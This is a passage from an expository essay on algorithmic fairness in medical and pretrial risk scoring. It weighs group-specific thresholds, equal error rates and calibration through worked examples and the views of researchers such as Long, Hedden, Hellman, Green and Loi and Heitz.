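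Moon and colleagues support their argument with simulations and with data from Canadian child welfare and American cancer care. They conclude that removing bias from a model cannot solve the problem by itself. But a growing ratio does not always mean that injustice is growing. In the example, the difference in treatment rates falls from 19 percentage points to about 4, and group A gets more treatment because it needs more. A less accurate ranking would narrow the ratio by giving places to people with less need, while adding beds would narrow it without that drawback.

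### When a score understates need

A separate threshold does not necessarily wrong anyone if it corrects a misleading score, as in the diabetes example. Weerts and colleagues point out that this works only if the bias follows a regular pattern, such as lowering every score in one group by about the same amount.

In one example, a disease causes symptoms less often in one of two groups, so a model detects fewer of that group's cases. The hospital might know that it is missing people, but it has no evidence to identify them. If the hospital gave more of the group a treatment with severe side effects, it would mostly harm people who don't have the disease. Equal treatment rates can therefore be harmful in medicine even when both groups have the disease equally often.

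Equal rates can also harm people who are already victims of injustice. Weerts and colleagues describe a group with more disease because its members live where healthy food is scarce and expensive. Demographic parity would require the hospital to diagnose fewer of them, despite their higher risk. The injustice is a reason to improve their access to food, but meanwhile they need more treatment than other people.

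Some errors are hard to find because the care patients receive affects their outcomes. Paulus and Kent describe a model that predicts death in intensive care from the combined records of many hospitals. If some hospitals provide worse care or stop treatment earlier, more of their patients will die, and the model may learn to assign a higher risk of death to the kinds of patients they see. Doctors elsewhere may then withdraw treatment from such patients too soon, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm the prediction. The scores would match the recorded deaths but understate how well these patients could do with good care, so a hospital would not notice the problem by checking calibration.

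In that situation, making the model predict recorded deaths less accurately could improve patients' care. The hospital would need evidence about how similar patients fare with full treatment, which equalizing error rates would not provide.

A group-specific threshold also does little to help patients for whom a score predicts less well, because they need better predictions. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status.

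### What surveys show about accuracy and equality

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked Americans recruited online to choose between three hypothetical algorithms.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Compromise | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

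They varied the stakes. In medicine, the algorithm predicted either skin cancer risk or the severity of flu symptoms. In criminal justice, judges would use it to set either jail time or bail. In both fields, people gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were higher. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that a loss of accuracy is especially serious in healthcare and criminal justice.

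The result is also harder to interpret because the choices involved levelling down. The equal algorithm is worse than the most accurate one for women and much worse for men. The compromise gains one point for women and loses seven for men. Someone who chose the most accurate algorithm might care strongly about equality but object to harming both groups to achieve it. The survey would have separated these motives better if one option had been much more accurate for women and moderately less accurate for men.

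In another part of the study, Srivastava and colleagues showed participants two algorithms' predictions for ten imaginary people, along with the true outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Demographic parity best matched the answers of 80 of the 100 participants asked about crime and 73 of the 100 asked about skin cancer. The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine.

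This does not show that people want hospitals to use demographic parity. The paired algorithms were always equally accurate, so participants never had to say how many missed cancers they would accept in exchange for equal rates. They judged which algorithm discriminated more, not which one they would want for their own care. They were also younger and more liberal than the American population and had no personal stake in the answer.

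Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked directly about the trade-off in a larger survey, *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*. In 2023 they recruited 1,975 adults whose mix of ages, genders and ethnicities was close to the population's. In each of 12 cases from lending, insurance and healthcare, participants chose between a more accurate algorithm that ignored group membership and a less accurate one that aimed for equal impact.

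People chose the equal-impact algorithm in 53.5% of cases. Support for it fell sharply as it became less accurate than the alternative, and rose when the more accurate algorithm put a group at a greater disadvantage. Democrats tended to favour equal impact, while Republicans tended to favour accuracy. Most people therefore do not seem to treat either value as absolute, but they disagree about how much accuracy to give up for equality.

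Respondents' answers may also depend on how well they understood who would be worse off. In a sample case, the more accurate algorithm is right 90% of the time, but women are 20% more likely than men to be misclassified. The equal-impact algorithm is right 80% of the time. If half of the people are women, the first algorithm is wrong for about 11% of women and 9% of men. If the second makes errors equally often for both, it is wrong for 20% of each, which almost doubles the error rate for women. Even if "20% more likely" meant 20 percentage points, the error rate for women would stay at 20% and only the rate for men would rise. Some people who chose equal impact to help women might have answered differently if they had seen each group's error rate.

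A hospital can use surveys to learn which policies people would find acceptable, and perhaps whether unequal error rates would damage their trust. Surveys can also make the choice of a fairness standard more legitimate than if developers chose it alone. But a majority's approval would not make it right to refuse a patient worthwhile antibiotics, especially when the doctor could ask the patient directly. There is a stronger case for letting public opinion shape the rules for allocating intensive-care beds and organs, because patients' interests conflict and no one patient's consent can settle who should get them.

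## When a correction wrongs defendants or the public

When a court sets a threshold for detention, it weighs a defendant's liberty against other people's safety. Its mistakes can harm a defendant who is jailed but would have hurt nobody, or a neighbour who is attacked by a defendant the court released. A patient can choose their own treatment, but neither the defendant nor the neighbour can settle this matter alone.

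Suppose jailing any defendant does one unit of harm and a violent crime does four units of harm to its victim. The right threshold for detention is then a 25% risk of violent crime, because jailing four people at that risk prevents one crime on average. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, sets thresholds similarly but doubts that such calculations include everything that matters. Needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as cause harm, and it also hurts families and communities.

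### Who gains and who loses

A hypothetical court applies this 25% threshold to two groups of 1,000 defendants. Each defendant's score equals their true risk of committing a violent crime if released.

| Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 80 |
| 30% | 200 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 190 |
| 10% | 400 | 630 |

The court detains 400 people from group A and 180 from group B. Its false positive rate is 32% in group A and 13% in group B. It could equalize these rates by being more lenient with group A or harsher with group B, or it could be more lenient with everyone.

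| Change | People affected | Would offend if free | Would not offend | False positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A's threshold to 40% | 200 released | 60 | 140 | 13% and 13% |
| Lower B's threshold to 15% | 190 detained | 38 | 152 | 32% and 32% |
| Raise both thresholds to 40% | 300 released | 90 | 210 | 13% and 5% |

By the court's own weights, raising group A's threshold does as much net harm as 10 violent crimes, and lowering group B's threshold does as much net harm as 9.5. Different people bear the harm in each case. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of whoever makes the decisions, and that researchers should instead study how decisions change welfare across and within groups.

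Victims of violence often belong to the same racial group as their attackers. Suppose 70% of the victims here belong to group A. If the court raises group A's threshold, the benefit to the 200 people it releases is worth as much as preventing 50 crimes, but people in group A suffer 42 more crimes. Group A gains slightly overall, while group B suffers 18 more crimes and gains nothing. If more than five-sixths of the victims belonged to group A, that group would lose overall too. Even when group A gains overall, the released defendants get the benefit while other members of the group suffer the additional crimes.

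Lowering group B's threshold harms group B on balance, wherever the victims live, because the additional detentions do its members as much harm as 47.5 crimes and prevent only 38.

### One standard of risk

Opponents of correction argue that two defendants who pose the same danger and have the same amount to lose should get the same decision. If the court raised only group A's threshold, it would release 200 people at 30% risk from that group and keep 100 people at the same risk from group B in jail. Sharad Goel, who worked on the Florida estimates of how much crime parity would add, makes this case in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He thinks it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available, though not in every setting.

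Long's reason for the rule is that a threshold reflects how bad the court considers each kind of mistake, so a court that sets a lower threshold for one group treats needless detention of its members as less serious. A score that overstates one group's risk can have the same effect, even if no one intends it.

This reasoning allows different thresholds when detention does more harm to one group. Long thinks this may be true of Black defendants and their communities. If jail did 1.4 units of harm to each member of group A instead of 1, the right threshold for them would be 35%. The court should then release the 200 people at 30% risk. Releasing them would also equalize the false positive rates, but only by coincidence.

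A single standard of risk is hard to apply because everyone belongs to many groups. A single COMPAS threshold in Broward County would have held women to a harsher standard than men, even though scores indicated roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants. Scores based on arrests may also misstate the risk of offending. Long accepts that courts should correct this kind of error, but equalizing false positive rates would do so only by chance.

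To show why the rates themselves should not matter, Long imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course. Twenty students in the first section deserve an A and ten deserve a B, while in the second the numbers are reversed. Each B the teacher gives has a 20% chance of going to a paper that deserved an A. The teacher gives ten Bs in the first section, two of them wrongly, and twenty in the second, four of them wrongly. So in the first section 10% of the students who deserved an A got a B, compared with 40% in the second.

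A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but he has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, since the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. Long infers that if a difference in some rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in another group, nobody can complain on that basis that the procedure is unfair, so the difference alone does not make it unfair. Similarly, in the invented court, a harmless member of group A at 30% risk would also have gone to jail as a member of group B.

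This comparison changes only the defendant's group. A Black defendant might reply that if he had been born white, he would probably have had better schools, a safer neighbourhood and a shorter record. That is a serious complaint about American society, but it does not show that the court judged his record unfairly.

Long also considers what would happen if a high score brought a cash payment instead of jail. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a higher score threshold for Black people, so some of them would get nothing while white people with the same risk were paid. Equal false positive rates therefore cannot be a general measure of fairness to Black people.

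People may find equal false positive rates attractive because they confuse them with a fair lottery. If a caving trip has 120 places and the organizer knows which 150 people are short enough to go, each of them should have the same 20% chance of missing out. A court that knew which defendants were harmless could also give them equal chances of being jailed, but it would have no reason to jail any of them. Without that knowledge, a court can equalize harmless defendants' chances of being jailed only by also changing what happens to dangerous defendants.

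Long allows that high false positive rates can matter indirectly. Needless detentions may do more damage when they are concentrated in one community, and outsiders may draw prejudiced conclusions from them. Either effect would justify a higher threshold for that community. To decide how much higher, a court would have to estimate the additional damage separately.

### People and coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to find a plainly fair prediction that violates the usual fairness standards. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half.

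In room A, twelve people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have coins with a 60% chance of heads and ten have coins with a 40% chance. If everyone flips once and each group gets heads at exactly its stated rate, each room has ten heads and ten tails.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
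| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

In Hedden's example, the predictor violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, even though both rooms have the same base rate. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict. It is still the most accurate predictor possible, and it ignores which room a person is in. Raising room B's true positive rate to 90% would require predicting heads for three-quarters of the people there whose coins usually land tails. Hedden concludes that ten of the eleven standards he tests are unnecessary for fairness, the exception being calibration within groups.

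Hedden acknowledges that rooms are very different from races, since nobody has oppressed the people in room A for generations or influenced which coins they hold. But he points out that one counterexample refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal rates. He adds that people with real criminal records could be sorted into rooms at random. Even if the records reflected many injustices and the error rates differed between the rooms, the predictor would not be treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

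*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One possible difference is that a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the toss, whereas a court could often learn more about a defendant. If a score predicts poorly for one group because nobody collected useful information about it, the group's members have a complaint that people in room B do not. But changing a threshold cannot supply the missing information.

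Hedden's conclusion is also limited to predictions, and a court can use a fair prediction to make an unjust decision. Hedden lists different risk thresholds for different groups among the ways a society might respond to injustice without altering a fair algorithm. The coin example therefore shows that unequal error rates don't prove a tool unfair, but it leaves open whether a court should use group-specific thresholds for some other reason.

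### What unequal errors may reveal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives unequal errors more weight. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In Broward County, COMPAS's ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. This means that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk at a higher rate than it wrongly rated those who did as low risk, while the reverse was true for white defendants.

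Hellman treats such a difference as a warning that the data may be biased or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. She does not claim that the difference is itself unfair. Her main remedy is to make the tool more accurate, including by letting it use race to weigh other facts, as in the example of the two burglars.

The warning can also appear when every score is right and everyone faces the same threshold, as in the invented court, where the ratio is 0.95 for group A and 0.22 for group B. The ratio is therefore useful for deciding whether to inspect a tool, but it is a poor target for a correction. Calibration still matters despite the distinction between belief and action, because judges act on their beliefs, and a judge misled about one group's risk will treat that group differently.

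Decisions based on accurate risk scores can still compound injustice. Suppose group A's members are at higher risk because governments segregated their neighbourhoods and neglected their schools. If a court then jails more of them, it adds to a harm that the state helped to cause. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, takes this view of American pretrial detention. He attributes Black Americans' higher risk of committing crimes to past and present discrimination, and says biased policing does not fully explain the difference.

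But equal false positive rates would not solve this problem. Green points out that a perfect risk tool would have a false positive rate of zero in every group, yet courts using it would still jail more Black defendants. The right adjustment would depend on how much injustice a person had suffered, so a court that used race as a stand-in would adjust too much for some defendants and too little for others. Releasing more people would also expose their neighbours to more crime, and many of those neighbours have suffered the same injustice.

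### Whether fairness requires calibration

If fairness does not require equal error rates, it may not require calibration either. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past sexism, far more of the men have the necessary experience. Among both the men and the women, a hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

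| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 84% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

Researchers often test for hiring bias by sending out identical applications under male and female names. This test would find no bias in the committee. Yet its verdicts are not calibrated, because a favourable verdict is much less reliable for a woman than for a man. To make it equally reliable, the committee would have to favour men, which few people would call fairer.

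Lippert-Rasmussen finds no difference between hiring and sentencing that would make calibration a requirement of fairness only in court. An algorithm that made the same decisions as a hiring committee would be just as fair to the applicants. He also thinks it makes no difference whether the decision harms or benefits people, or whether a state or a company makes it.

He then uses Long's argument to challenge calibration as a requirement of fairness. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of being wrongly approved by the committee, and his chance would be the same if he were a woman. He therefore has no reason to prefer being a woman and, by Long's test, no complaint about the lack of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that uncalibrated decisions are not unfair if the lack of calibration comes from different base rates. The related article *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* also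 limits the argument to such cases.

He therefore thinks post-hoc interventions to equalize error rates could, in principle, serve fairness. But he does not argue that American judges should adopt them. Preventing crime and keeping the courts politically legitimate also matter, and either might outweigh the gain in fairness.

The hiring example supports such interventions less than it seems to. The committee ignores sex and would have to start using it to achieve calibration. Similarly, COMPAS does not use race as an input, and a court would have to start using race to equalize the tool's error rates. People may approve of the committee simply because it judges every application the same way. That would be a reason not to introduce sex into the committee's decisions or race into the court's.

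Group-specific thresholds also do badly on the test that Long and Lippert-Rasmussen share. If the court raised only group A's threshold, a group B defendant at 30% risk would stay in jail but would have gone home as a member of group A, so he has a reason to wish he belonged to that group. This does not prove that the policy is unfair, because his preference may not amount to a justified complaint, but the policy's defenders can no longer use the test to show that it is fair.

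*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) argues that the answer depends on what the score is for. Loi and Heitz count a practice as unfair if it is wrongful discrimination, which requires, among other things, that it leave one group worse off than another. Their first example is a service that predicts whether people will enjoy a film. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1, watching one they don't is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so people should watch only if their chance of enjoying the film is above 50%. If the scores are right for women but wrong for men, men will spend more evenings on films they don't enjoy.

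Equal error rates would not solve the problem with the films. Suppose men and women are misled into watching films equally often, but the men had a 10% chance of enjoying theirs and the women had a 40% chance. The average loss per mistaken viewing is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In Loi and Heitz's second example, a judge uses different thresholds for men and women, so that the error rates match but a "high risk" label means different things for each. The only harm they count is keeping a harmless person in prison, and each case counts equally. Harmless men and harmless women then suffer equally on average, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate, even though the labels are not calibrated.

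Their conclusion depends heavily on whose harm they count. They leave out the harm to victims of people the judge releases and the liberty that dangerous people lose in prison. They also average over harmless people only, and note that averaging over all defendants would lead to a different requirement. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged 22% of all Black defendants and 14% of all white defendants. A correction that brought the false positive rate to 30% in both groups would have wrongly flagged 15% of all Black defendants and 18% of all white defendants, so white defendants would have suffered more needless harm per person.

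Loi and Heitz accept that different accounts of harm would lead to different requirements, and that a practice can be wrong without being discriminatory. They show that calibration is not always necessary for fairness to defendants, but a court is also accountable to the public.

### Freeing more people or jailing more

The two ways of equalizing the invented court's rates do almost the same net harm, but lowering group B's threshold is much harder to justify. The court would jail 190 people who should be released under its own standard, because their group's error rate was too low. Four out of five of them would have harmed nobody. This is levelling down, since nobody in group A would go free as a result. The small benefit is that 38 people would be spared a violent crime.

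Raising group A's threshold takes nothing from defendants in group B, and the state stops jailing 140 people who would have done no harm. However, 60 more people become victims. They can complain that the court released people it considered too dangerous to release, and a court has a duty to protect them. Still, a free society already accepts some crime for the sake of liberty. Even before any correction, people the court releases at 10% and 20% risk commit 181 violent crimes. Although it is little comfort to the victim, a state that jails a harmless person is also morally different from one that fails to prevent someone else's crime.

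This difference between the two corrections disappears if the court has to detain a fixed number of people, as in the Florida estimates.

If the court raised only group A's threshold, the 100 defendants in group B at 30% risk would have the strongest complaint. They could ask why a 30% risk justifies jailing them but not people in group A. The court would have a good answer if jail does more harm to people in group A. If its only aim was to match a rate, it could not give the group B defendants a reason that relates to them, and it should consider releasing them too.

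Raising the threshold to 40% for everyone would free 210 harmless people and lead to 90 more violent crimes. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8, but the ratio of group A's rate to group B's would rise from 2.4 to 2.7. Anyone who judged the court by that ratio, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, would see a worse disparity even though far fewer harmless people from group A were in jail.

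Whether this change is an improvement depends on how bad a detention is compared with a violent crime. The court currently treats a detention as one-quarter as bad, and by that weighting the change does as much net harm as 15 violent crimes. If a detention is four-tenths as bad, the change does as much net good as preventing 30 violent crimes. In that case the 25% threshold was too low for both groups, and it led the court to wrongly detain twice as many people in group A as in group B. Raising only group A's threshold would have prevented two-thirds of those wrongful detentions.

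Some evidence suggests that courts undervalue liberty. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short stays in jail so harmful that detention would be justified only for people at extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people. Answers to hypothetical choices may be unreliable, and another method could give a different risk threshold for detention. But this evidence bears directly on where the threshold should be, which a court cannot determine by comparing error rates between groups. Long suggests that abolishing most pretrial detention would be fairer than any way of carrying it out.

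### Changing what follows from a score

Green thinks the debate about thresholds is too narrow because it assumes that a judge can only release or detain. He proposes reducing the difference in risk between groups by widening access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which studies have linked to less crime, and by repealing laws that criminalised minorities' behaviour in order to subjugate them. He also proposes reducing the harm that comes with a high score by detaining fewer people, whatever their risk, and responding to risk with practical support.

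According to Green, several places have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending, and some support programs have improved defendants' lives and lowered their risk. He also cites research finding that pretrial detention prevents crime in the short term but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. If that were true of the defendants at 30% risk in the invented court, releasing them would not increase crime in the long run. But the finding is an average, so detention may still prevent crimes by the most dangerous defendants.

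Offering support would reverse the ethics of the correction. A false positive would give someone help he did not need, while a missed case would leave someone without help, and he might hurt another person. Raising group A's threshold to 40% would then deny support to 200 of its members, as in Long's example of the cash payment. A program with limited places would still need to decide whom to help first, but its mistakes would be much less serious.

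A judge who has to decide today about a defendant at 30% risk still needs a threshold, because better schools and housing will not help with that decision. Green's proposals can, however, reduce how many people the threshold applies to and how much they lose. They also address the injustice that makes unequal detention rates so troubling, which adjusting a threshold does not.

Narayanan doubts that we can learn much about what happens to defendants from a tool's error rates. After Kentucky introduced a risk tool, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although the tool was no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, releases of Black and white defendants rose by similar amounts. A corrected tool with equal false positive rates could have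 produced the same disparity.

Judges also overrule scores, sometimes for good reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they had information it lacked. He and his co-authors on an earlier book regard fairness measures as diagnostics that can reveal discrimination in a whole system, and they oppose imposing them as constraints.

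Risk scores affect decisions more directly in some settings than in others. Moving a cut point on PATTERN, the federal prison tool, directly changes who is eligible for early release, but a judge at a bail hearing may ignore the score. The Florida estimates of additional crime are based on the assumption that the court follows its thresholds exactly, so they may misstate the harm of a correction, and its supporters may likewise misstate the benefit. To measure the actual effects, a court would have to compare detentions and crimes in each group before and after the change.
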